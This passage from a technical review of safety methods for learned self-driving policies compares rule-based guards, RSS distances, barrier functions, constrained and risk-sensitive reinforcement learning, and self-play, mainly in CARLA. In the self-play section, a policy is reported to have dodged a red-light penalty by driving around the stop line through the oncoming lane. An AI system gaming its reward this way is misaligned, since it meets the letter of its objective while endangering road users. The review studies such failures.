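| Steering | the steering is too sharp for the speed | steering |

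The central rule, the planned-path rule, considers only obstacles within a corridor around the waypoints, so the car doesn't brake for vehicles parked at the kerb or for oncoming traffic on a bend. If the waypoints swing out around an obstacle, the corridor narrows to let the car pass. The camera identifies objects and the radar measures their speed. A separate radar check catches any solid object on the path, even if the network can't identify it.

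The steering rule uses the bicycle model from the previous section. At a given steering angle, sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the permitted steering to a quarter, but never below a fixed minimum.

The guard then sends the allowed command closest to the one TFv6 proposed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem, but each rule limits either the pedal or the steering, so the solution is to clip each value separately. Suppose TFv6 proposes a pedal value of 0.6, the planned-path rule allows at most 0.2, and the red-light rule allows at most −0.3. The guard sends −0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged. The guard can slow the car or reduce its steering, but it can't steer around an obstacle.

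### The safe distance

The planned-path rule takes its safe distance from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the set of formulas also used for the checker in Zhang and colleagues' intersection experiment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe that no car can rule out every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbouring car that swerves into it. RSS therefore defines how a car must drive so that it never causes an accident.

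One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The guard's safe distance for this rule has the same form as in the German motorway rules discussed earlier, with v, b and t for the speed, braking and delay of the car behind, and u and c for the speed and strongest braking of the car in front:

```
safe distance = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)
```

The formula compares only the points where the two cars would stop, which is enough as long as b is smaller than c. Once the two cars are at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

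If the ego vehicle travels at 14 metres per second and the lead car at 8, with braking of 6 and 8 metres per second squared respectively and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the safe distance is 7 + 16.3 − 4, or about 19.3 metres. At a gap of 15 metres, the highest speed the formula allows is 12.4 metres per second, so the guard would restrict the pedals.

The original RSS formula also accounts for the car behind accelerating during the delay. An acceleration of 2 metres per second squared raises the safe distance to 22 metres. The guard's formula omits this term, but the guard blocks the throttle when an obstacle is on the path and not clearly pulling away.

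The result also depends on c, which the car behind can't know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if c is set extremely high, the car behind has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. This raises the safe distance only from 19.3 to 23.3 metres in the example, but from 33.8 to 90 metres for two cars at 30 metres per second, which would prevent normal traffic flow. The researchers want regulators to help set these values.

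For oncoming traffic, the guard replaces v with the closing speed and drops the last term. If the other car approaches at 8 metres per second, the closing speed is 22 metres per second and the safe distance is 22 × 0.5 + 22²/12, or 51.3 metres. But if that car never brakes, the ego vehicle stops only about 5 metres in front of it, and the other car hits it less than a second later. RSS avoids this by requiring both cars to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats this shared responsibility as a separate case in its formal verification of RSS.

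RSS also has a rule about areas with limited visibility. The guard has no such rule, so it can't help in the crosswalk scene with Ben.

### Stopping at a red light

For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

```
v_stop = √(2 · braking · distance)
pedal limit = (v_stop − v) / v_comfort
```

If the light is 10 metres ahead and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, v_stop is √120, or about 11 metres per second. The constant v_comfort scales the difference between v_stop and the car's speed to the range of the pedals. If it is 5, a car at 14 metres per second gets a limit of −0.61, so it has to apply at least 61% of its full braking. That car needs 16.3 metres to stop, so it will pass the light unless its brakes are stronger than the formula assumes.

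The rule should have acted earlier, but its formula makes that difficult. At 16.3 metres from the light, v_stop equals the car's speed and the pedal limit is 0, so the car coasts when it needs to brake at the full 6 metres per second squared. The limit tightens as the car gets closer, but by then the car has lost some of the distance it needed to stop. The published rule measures distance to a point with a buffer, which may make up for this.

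Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the guard's corrections safe by construction as long as the car perceives the hazard correctly. That claim seems too strong for this formula. The rule also weakens the limit when the network is unsure that the light is red, so the car brakes more gently.

### Results on altered and familiar routes

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, the benchmark that pairs familiar CARLA hazards with altered versions. Each driver drove the 100 routes in each set three times. The last row of the table is the harmonic mean of the first two rows.

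| | TFv6, familiar | With guard, familiar | TFv6, altered | With guard, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate (%) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

On the altered routes, the guard cut the failure rate from 29.3% to 18.7%. It helped, for example, when TFv6 treated a wall with a road painted on it as open road. The next table gives the percentage of routes with each kind of infraction.

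| Infraction | TFv6 | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3 | 92.0 |

Timeouts also rose, by 5 to 8 percentage points. If the table covers the 300 runs on altered routes, pedestrian collisions fell from about 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10. The drop of four vehicle collisions could easily be chance. Some of the slow driving may come from the speed rule, which applies an urban speed limit even though the Fail2Drive map includes rural roads.

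The figures for TFv6 without the guard come from the public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. Some of the difference may therefore reflect variation between runs, though variation alone probably doesn't explain a gain of more than ten points in success rate.

On Bench2Drive, where the hazards are familiar to TFv6, the guard lowered the driving score from 94.5 to 89 and the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The 99.0% is hard to reconcile with a driving score of 94.5. A route without penalties scores 100, so a success rate of 99% should mean a driving score of at least 99, unless the two measures count different infractions. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also measured a driving score of 94.5, but a success rate of only 85.9%.

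### Does the driving score undervalue caution?

The guard improved the success rate on altered routes by 15% in relative terms, but the driving score by only 0.6%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attribute the small gain to the way the driving score is calculated, because a car that crashes far along a route can outscore one that waits for a gap in traffic that never opens. They want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome instead of giving them different weights.

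The driving score sometimes ranks a crash above a cautious stop. Under CARLA's version 2.0 formula, a car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route scores 60. A car that stops permanently halfway scores at most 50, but one that stops after 80% of the route can score 80. Whether stopping scores higher than crashing therefore depends on where the hazard is on the route, which has nothing to do with safety.

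Waiting can also score better than crashing. If a scenario blocks the car for four minutes, the simulator releases the car and multiplies its score by 0.7. A car that then finishes the route scores 70, compared with 60 after hitting a vehicle or 50 after hitting a pedestrian. But one full penalty for low speed reduces the 70 to 49, which is lower than the score after either crash.

That low-speed penalty may explain much of the disagreement between the two measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two ways of scoring Bench2Drive. One includes low speed in the driving score, and the other reports it separately as efficiency, which gives the same driver a higher score. The guard's driving score on altered routes seems to include the penalty, because at 80.0 it is below the success rate of 81.3%. The success rate must have ignored low speed, since 92% of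 routes had a low-speed infraction. A driving score without the penalty would show whether the metric undervalues cautious stops or mainly penalises slow driving.

Benchmarks can also overvalue caution. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calculates that, under CARLA's older scoring formula, a driver with an infraction coefficient below 0.907 got its best score by stopping before the end of the route. Bench2Drive's original comfort measure rewarded standing still. UniAD and VAD, which were stationary for nearly half the time, had the two highest comfort scores of eight drivers but the two lowest driving scores.

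A stopped car can also be a hazard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. In one of the guard's test drives, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard found no safe command and stopped the car. The drive ended in a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road, a car stopped in the oncoming lane could cause a head-on crash. If benchmarks put all cautious stops in one category, this stop would count the same as waiting at a crosswalk, so it would be better to report stops that force other traffic to avoid the car separately.

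### Beyond braking

Rules can also get a stalled car moving. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added rules with timers to a trained parking policy in CARLA. The rules intervene when the car leaves the permitted area, brakes late, stalls or keeps switching between commands. In 384 attempts, failures fell from 57 to 9. However, they set the thresholds by hand to address failures they had seen, tested in a single car park, and gave the rules exact coordinates from the simulator. They don't claim that the result carries over to other car parks or real vehicles.

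Another option is to change the trained policy itself. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a method that estimates whether the car is safe and, if not, whether it can still recover. The edited policy intervenes more often in scenarios that were originally unsafe. In a test on 1,708 scenarios from the nuPlan planning benchmark, it repaired a larger share of unsafe cases than the 45.5% repaired by a policy trained for safety with reinforcement learning. But an engineer can check a written rule more easily than an estimate of recoverability.

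### Rules for changing conditions

The guard's rules stay the same wherever the car drives. Lei and Zhu (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Meta-Reinforcement Lookahead Learning Achieves Safe Self-Driving in Non-Stationary Environments*, designed a system, NUMERLA, that is meant to adjust both the policy and its rules during a drive. At each step it works like this:

1. The car estimates which *mode* its surroundings are in, such as whether pedestrians are obeying the signals.
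2. A list of logical conditions matches the mode to a set of allowed policies. The first condition that holds decides which set applies.
3. The car uses recorded training drives to estimate the reward over the next few steps, and adjusts its policy within the allowed set.

If no condition covers a new mode, the system can extend an existing rule or create one. Lei and Zhu give the example of a driver who moves from New York to Texas and has to learn about deer on the road.

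The CARLA test of NUMERLA used one car and one pedestrian. The car controlled only its throttle and brake, and got no information about the pedestrian or the signal until it was within 15 metres of them. The table gives collision rates in percent for three starting distances. The first number is for a pedestrian who follows the signal, and the second is for a jaywalker. COLA adapts its policy as NUMERLA does but has no rules.

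| Starting distance | Reinforcement learning | COLA | NUMERLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 71.8 / 43.8 | 20.1 / 19.0 | 0 / 0 |
| 25 m | 25.1 / 35.0 | 9.1 / 15.6 | 0 / 0 |
| 35 m | 30.3 / 34.1 | 11.3 / 15.4 | 0.04 / 0.03 |

These results support adding rules to a policy that adapts, but they don't show whether updating the rules helps. NYU Tandon, Lei and Zhu's engineering school, announced that NUMERLA continuously updates its safety constraints, but Lei and Zhu kept the constraints fixed in all their experiments. They also didn't test the same rules with a policy that doesn't adapt, so the rules alone might have prevented nearly all the collisions. The collision rates of 0.04% and 0.03% are also puzzling, because one collision in the reported 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%.

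### Logic before the trajectory

A guard that acts on the final command can reject a bad plan but can't suggest a better one. Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, apply logic earlier. Their planner, NS-Plan, turns each detected object into facts about its type, distance, speed and time to collision. A large language model then writes three to six rules for the scene, each with a suggested action from a set of nine and a target speed from a set of six.

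Clingo, a solver for answer set programming, combines these rules with fixed safety rules and settles conflicts by priority. Emergencies come first, then precautions, then legal compliance and efficiency. If a green light triggers a rule for driving on and a pedestrian triggers a rule for yielding, the car yields.

The decision then influences the trajectory by changing the input to the network that plans the path and by shifting the starting speed in a bicycle model. The network adds a limited correction to the bicycle model's path. Training encourages the network to follow the decision, but nothing checks that the final trajectory follows it.

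Wei and AbdAlmageed first tested NS-Plan on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Its average collision rate over three seconds was 0.07%, compared with 0.09% for MomAD, the planner it builds on. On a subset with many turns, the rate was 0.07%, compared with 0.32% for MomAD. When they tested the parts separately on the full set, adding only the logic or only the bicycle model raised the collision rate from 0.09% to 0.11%, while adding both lowered it to 0.08%. The logic alone did bring the planned path closer to the human driver's.

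In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, NS-Plan reached a driving score of 50.2 and a success rate of 21.8%, compared with 47.9 and 18.1% for MomAD. NS-Plan succeeded on about eight more of the 220 routes than MomAD, but it was far below TFv6. The language model took about a second per scene, so in these tests it updated the rules only every 1.5 seconds. A car at 14 metres per second travels 21 metres in that time. Clingo ran ten times a second and could respond to new facts between updates, but if a pedestrian stepped out just after an update, it had to rely on the fixed safety rules and on rules written for an empty road.

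## How does safe reinforcement learning without symbolic rules compare?

The methods in the last four sections start from rules about named things, such as crosswalks and solid lines. Many researchers try to make cars that learn to drive safer without such rules. They limit how often the car may crash, use equations of motion to keep it out of danger, or give it far more practice.

### A limit on expected collisions

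*Constrained reinforcement learning* counts collisions as a cost, separate from the reward. The policy must maximise its expected return J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C at or below a limit d. The most common method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian approach, which combines the two in one objective:

```
L = J_R − λ·(J_C − d)
```

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm adjusts it after every policy update, with a step size α:

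```
λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − d))
```

While the cost J_C exceeds the limit d, J_C − d is positive and λ rises. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

In the tractor example from the first section, suppose a successful pass earns 60 points, following earns 30, and a crash earns nothing and has a cost of 1. Passing ends in a crash 5% of the time, and the designer allows crashes on 1% of drives. At first λ is 0 and the car always passes, so its expected cost is 0.05. If α is 1,000, λ rises by 40 with each update. At λ = 540, passing is worth 57 − 27 = 30 points, the same as following. Above that value, the car stays behind the tractor, its cost drops to zero, and λ falls by 10 per update until passing scores higher again. In the long run the car passes on about one update in five, which gives the permitted crash rate of 1%.

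This improves on tuning a penalty by trial and error, because the designer sets an acceptable crash rate and the algorithm finds the penalty. But the policy will crash as often as the limit allows if doing so increases its reward. The car also exceeds the limit while λ is still rising. Very low limits are hard to enforce. If the designer allows one crash per million drives, a batch of 1,000 drives will almost always contain none, and a single crash puts the measured rate at 1,000 times the limit.

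Training can also become unstable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, analyse a version in which the penalty counts violations but gives no credit for a safety margin, so λ can rise but never fall. Since the policy updates grow in proportion to λ, a car that keeps breaking the limit gets larger and larger updates. Their alternative gives the car a budget z for straying from its planned path, and trains it to reduce whichever is larger, the safety violation or the overspending:

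```
minimise max( safety violation, tracking cost − z )
```

If the violation is 3 and the overspending is 2, the training update targets safety, and no multiplier magnifies it. In simulation and in tests that included a real vehicle, this method trained more stably than Lagrangian methods and met the safety requirements.

### Temporal logic and an ordinary cost on the same CARLA task

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same Lagrangian method but derives its costs from linear temporal logic formulas. A monitor for each formula checks the drive and adds a preset cost for every violation. The experiment compared this method with PPO-Lagrangian, which has no temporal rules, and with two methods that override actions. Each method trained for 100,000 steps in CARLA's Town 2, in three separate runs. The table gives the average and spread across runs.

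| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| PPO with hard braking as an override | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| PPO with a shield | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.04 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Temporal logic, strict limit | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.08 ± 0.11 |
| Temporal logic, relaxed limit | 0.17 ± 0.15 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Collision cost only, loose limit | 0.19 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.30 |

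Temporal logic had the lowest average collision rates, but the spreads overlap too much for three runs to establish a difference. The version without temporal rules (last row) did about as well on average as the relaxed version, though its route completion varied greatly. In another test, the collision rate without the collision rule was 0.16, no higher than in the relaxed version with the rule.

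The multipliers suggest that the rules had little influence by the end of training. With the relaxed limit, λ finished at 0.00 to two decimal places, so violations no longer affected the updates. With the strict limit of 0.02, the average cost was still 0.25 and λ had reached only 0.03. None of these cars could drive competently, and the best completed about a quarter of its route after training for a tiny fraction of the 300 million steps that Jaeger and colleagues used for CaRL.

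Direct comparisons like this one seem to be rare. Most of the rule-based CARLA studies in earlier sections compare a system with an unprotected learner or with versions of itself. There is currently no good evidence from CARLA on whether symbolic rules or a well-tuned cost function works better.

### Weighing the worst outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so good results on most drives can outweigh a rare disaster. *Risk-sensitive* learning gives bad outcomes more weight. A common risk measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average return over the worst fraction β of outcomes. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to predict the distribution of returns for an action, and trains the policy to prefer actions with a high CVaR.

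In the original tractor example, a crash leaves the car with −100 points. If the crash risk is 5%, passing earns 52 points on average, well above the 30 for following. But with β at 0.1, only the worst 10% of outcomes count. Half of those are crashes and half are successful passes, so their average is −20 and the car stays behind the tractor. This β lowers the highest acceptable crash risk from 18.75% to 1.875%. The designer still decides how to trade speed against safety by choosing β, though the tradeoff is less obvious.

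Li, Yu and colleagues also train several copies of the network. When the copies disagree, the car is probably in an unfamiliar situation, so a separate safety filter becomes stricter. In simulations of intersections without signals, their method balanced safety and efficiency better than other safe learning methods, including in situations unlike those in training.

### Control barrier functions

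That safety filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero or more as long as the car is in a safe state. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

```
dh/dt ≥ −κ·h
```

where κ is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, and can brake at up to b. A natural choice for h is the distance left over after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b). The distance shrinks by v each second, and accelerating at a lengthens the stopping distance by v·a/b each second. That gives dh/dt = −v − v·a/b, and the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration:

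```
a ≤ b·(κ·h/v − 1)
```

The table shows the limit for a car at 14 metres per second, with b at 7 metres per second squared and κ at 0.5 per second.

| Distance to obstacle (m) | h (m) | Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 26 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 6 | −5.5 |
| 14 | 0 | −7.0 |

The filter applies the allowed acceleration closest to the one the policy outputs. It therefore starts braking gently and reaches full braking at the last point where the car can still stop. The safety guard's red-light formula from the previous section would let the car coast at that point. A larger κ makes the car brake later and harder.

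The guarantee holds only if the car can brake at rate b. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, it needs 28 metres to stop. At 20 metres the filter still calculates a margin of 6 metres, although a collision is already unavoidable without steering. The choice of h also matters. If h were the distance alone, its rate of change would depend only on speed, and the inequality would not constrain the pedals. For such cases, Li, Yu and colleagues use *high-order* barrier functions, which also account for how acceleration changes the speed.

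*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a test of its safety filter on a poorly trained policy in four traffic scenarios. Over five 30-second runs per scenario, the policy averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the filter and none with it. This is a good result for the filter, since the policy clearly contributed little to safety.

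A barrier filter can also protect a car during training. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) starts with unsafe policies and trains them further behind a filter, with a penalty whenever the filter changes an action. The best filters prevented collisions during this training in all 20 runs. Afterward, the policy drove safely even with the filter off. With it on, the filter changed 6.1% of the policy's actions, compared with 13.7% before the further training. This result is more encouraging than Alshiekh and colleagues' warning that a policy trained behind a shield may still depend on it. The penalty probably matters because it shows which of the policy's proposed actions were bad.

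### Hidden pedestrians in CARLA

A barrier function based on visible obstacles can't protect Ben while the van hides him, but a *reachability check* can. It calculates everywhere another road user could reach while the car follows its planned path, and rejects the plan if the car and that road user could collide.

Suppose Ben could be standing 3 metres from a point on the car's path. The car is 15 metres from that point, travels at 10 metres per second and is 5 metres long, so it will occupy the point from 1.5 to 2 seconds from now. If the designer assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second, Ben could be there after 1.5 seconds, and the check rejects the plan. If the assumed maximum is 1 metre per second, he needs at least 3 seconds, and the plan passes.

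Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, tested a less absolute approach in CARLA. Their car approaches a crossing where a parked truck hides pedestrians, who step out at random times and walk at 1 metre per second. Repeated simulations first estimate Ψ, the probability of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds, for many combinations of position and speed. The controller then treats this probability much like a barrier function. If the designer tolerates a risk of ε, it requires

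```
dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2·(Ψ − (1 − ε))
```

For example, when ε is 0.1 and Ψ is 0.85, the car has to drive so that Ψ rises by at least 0.01 per second. While Ψ is above 0.9, ordinary cruise control keeps controlling the car. The controller doesn't learn, but a learned policy could use the same constraint.

The table compares six drivers from three starting points, with 50 drives each. It gives the percentage of drives without a collision, then the average travel time in seconds.

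| Driver | 180 m away, 2 m/s | 120 m away, 6 m/s | 60 m away, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' controller | 98 / 26.9 | 98 / 23.5 | 100 / 11.2 |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 100 / 55.5 | 98 / 31.4 | 98 / 22.6 |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96 / 34.6 | 96 / 28.8 | 98 / 25.3 |
| Reachability check | 94 / 38.3 | 90 / 29.2 | 82 / 27.5 |
| TransFuser | 53 / 33.8 | 70 / 19.1 | 80 / 8.3 |
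| Tracks a target speed | 100 / 32.7 | 74 / 9.3 | 90 / 14.9 |

The new controller was about as safe as the cautious drivers and much faster. The reachability check should have prevented every collision, since it assumed the pedestrians' true maximum speed. Wang and colleagues blame some of the collisions that still happened on an inaccurate model of how the car moves, an error that can break such a guarantee.

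Their own controller also had an easy test in one respect, because the pedestrians behaved exactly as modelled in its simulations. Fifty drives are too few to confirm a target of 95%, since one collision in 50 is compatible with a true collision rate of about 10%.

TransFuser learned to imitate an expert from recorded drives. Learning *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings, avoids crashes during training and can also use rewards instead of imitation. But *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that recordings of human drivers cover a limited range of situations and often give the car no feedback on its own actions, so small errors build up. Wang and colleagues suspect TransFuser did badly because this crossing differed from what it was trained on.

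### Dangerous traffic and self-play

Serious hazards are rare in ordinary driving, so another approach is to train on more of them. SafeBench generates dangerous traffic for testing, but such traffic can also be used for training. In *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, Rana and Malhi (2021) trained pairs of DQN agents in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. One agent in each pair learned in normal traffic and the other among drivers who accelerated and steered erratically. The tasks included lane changes, roundabouts and intersections, with up to three times the usual traffic.

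The agents trained in dangerous traffic earned more reward, and their advantage grew as traffic got denser. But the score combined tests in normal and dangerous traffic, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the dangerous kind. Average reward also doesn't measure how many crashes the training prevented. CaRL's weaker results on Bench2Drive, which includes many hazards it never trained on, suggest that this approach has limits in CARLA too.

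*Self-play* produces difficult traffic without a script, because copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. As the policy improves, so do the other drivers, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, took this furthest with a simulator called Gigaflow. Their policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated driver received its own random reward weights, so some were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic.

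The finished policy set records on CARLA and two benchmarks based on recorded traffic, without training on any of them. Its driving scores were 93, 99 and 92 on three older sets of CARLA routes. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 recorded scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. Like CaRL, it received the positions of other vehicles directly.

In Gigaflow, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but every other vehicle in the simulation ran the same policy with its most cautious settings. The result therefore isn't comparable to the figure Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give for reference, that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can drift away from human behaviour and then fail to coordinate with people.

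A fifth of the policy's infractions in CARLA came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that avoiding these would require drastic overfitting to the scenario. That seems too pessimistic for pedestrians who come from behind an obstacle, since Wang and colleagues' controller avoided most of these collisions by slowing down in advance.

A later attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach shows how much the results depend on the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The network that was better at avoiding collisions hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy, but its driving scores on the same three sets of routes were 29, 17 and 23.

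Many of its infractions followed from what the reward left out:

- Of 110 red-light violations, about 16% were deliberate in effect. The reward penalised crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane. Most of the others came from a difference between CARLA's definition of a violation and the one used in training.
- The reward had no term for stop signs. In 62% of 117 violations, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.
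- The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians. The car stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in only 39% of 64 tests.

Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car gave way in only one of 63 junction tests, so the policy had apparently not learned what stop lines mean. The cars learned to take turns by avoiding collisions, but they did not learn who should go first.

Engineers can add explicit constraints to a self-play policy after training it. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, replaced the last layer of two trained policies with a planner that keeps the car between the road edges and outside an ellipse around each nearby vehicle. They then trained each modified policy to imitate its original. The table compares the modified policies with versions trained the same way but without the planner. It shows the sum of the collision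 and off-road rates, in percent, averaged over nine runs.

| Test scenes | Small policy | Small, constrained | Large policy | Large, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA maps | 22.6 | 18.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| nuPlan | 20.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Waymo, not used in training | 29.9 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

The constraints helped the weak policy most, and helped the strong one mainly in unfamiliar places. The tests used a faster simulator with CARLA's maps, not CARLA itself.

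The remaining failures are unsurprising because the planner looks only one second ahead and brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 14 metres per second, a stationary car 24 metres ahead is already too close to stop for, but still beyond the distance the plan covers. The planner can also break a constraint, at a penalty, so that it always produces a plan.

### How these methods differ from written rules

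The table compares what each method can promise. For reinforcement learning methods, it assumes that training succeeds.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a safety game | the car never breaks the specification | traffic stays within the model, and the facts are correct | rules and a traffic model |
| Rules in the reward | none | – | rules and weights |
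| Constrained learning | average cost stays within the limit | traffic resembles training | costs and a limit |
| Barrier function | the car stays in the safe set | correct measurements and vehicle model, and a safe action exists | the safe set and κ |
| Reachability check | no collision during the plan | nobody exceeds the assumed speeds, and the vehicle model is accurate | maximum speeds and a time horizon |
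| Risk-sensitive learning or self-play | none | – | reward terms, and β or the weights |

Methods without symbolic rules can therefore also provide guarantees, but they still need a specification. *CRLLK* (2025) uses constrained learning to keep a car in its lane, with a collision cost of 1 if the car hits an obstacle or boundary and 0 otherwise. This cost is a rule with one predicate, and it does not penalize driving past a waiting pedestrian or through an empty junction on red. The barrier function in the braking example is also a rule, "always be able to stop before the obstacle", written as an equation.

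The choice of notation affects which rules are easy to write. Equations suit distances, speeds and braking, for which logical rules need awkward thresholds, while logic is better for priority, exceptions and the order of events, which a collision cost does not capture. According to Delavari and colleagues, the most common reward terms in CARLA concern collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre, and these cover little of the traffic code. Neither notation helps when a concept lacks a workable definition. For example, Sisask and colleagues would like to reward giving way at stop lines, but have not found a general method for telling whether a car has done so.

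Caution reduces progress with or without symbolic rules. In Wang and colleagues' test, a controller that braked at any risk took roughly twice as long from two of the three starting points as one that accepted a small risk. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that purely binary penalties in CARLA produced a car that hardly moved, much like the car that Asodia and colleagues trained without two of their efficiency rules. With the constraints that Hartmann and Naghizadeh added, the large policy still reached 3.91 goals per vehicle on CARLA's maps, compared with 3.95 without them. Each study measures progress differently, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that a car loses less time when its response depends on how large the risk is.

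The clearest advantage of explicit constraints, symbolic or not, is that they make failures easier to explain. If a car with a shield hits Ben, an engineer can check whether OnCrosswalk(ben) was missing or the rule was wrong. With a barrier function, the engineer can check the measured distance and the assumed braking. Hartmann and Naghizadeh can similarly trace a failure to a constraint, a cost or a target. Constrained learning produces only a final penalty weight for collisions, which doesn't help an engineer explain a particular crash. Sisask and colleagues had to watch more than 200 recorded violations to work out what their policy was doing, though they could describe the missing rule in a sentence once they found the gap in the red-light penalty.

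## How far can results from CARLA be trusted on real roads?

A collision rate from CARLA can be misleading because the test may include too few drives to measure it reliably. The simulator may also differ from real roads in ways that more drives can't fix.

### What 100 simulated drives can show

If a car completes 100 drives without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 3% per drive. This is because, if the true chance of a collision on each drive is p, the chance of 100 collision-free drives is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. For n collision-free drives, the bound is roughly 3/n. The intersection shield of Zhang and colleagues had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which gives a bound of 0.15%.

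Differences between systems are just as uncertain. In dense traffic with a partly hidden pedestrian, the emergency-braking system of Asodia and colleagues collided on 3 of 100 drives (95% interval 0.6% to 8.5%), and a version with an earlier reward collided on 9 of 100 (4.2% to 16.4%). If the two systems were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. Reliably telling a true collision rate of 3% from one of 9% takes roughly 250 drives per system.

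Including the drives with a fully hidden pedestrian, the new system had 8 collisions in 200 drives and the comparison system had 20. If the two were equally safe, a gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the new system probably was safer in these scenes.

Running more test drives doesn't show how much the result depends on luck in training. Training starts from random weights and explores at random, so the same program can produce a good driver in one run and a bad one in the next. If a method produces a dangerous policy one time in five, three training runs will all turn out well about half the time. Two of the driving studies described earlier used three training runs. In one of them, the CARLA comparison of temporal-logic constraints, the strictest version had an average collision rate of 0.14 with a spread of 0.11. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 95% interval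 for the average extends up to 0.41, well above plain PPO's 0.26.

A performance gap between two methods may also reflect how carefully the researchers tuned each one. Delavari and colleagues describe a CARLA study in which larger training batches markedly reduced collisions after turns.

### How many miles would show that a car is safer than a person?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to deaths on real roads. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the number of death-free miles needed for confidence C is:

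```
n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)
```

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

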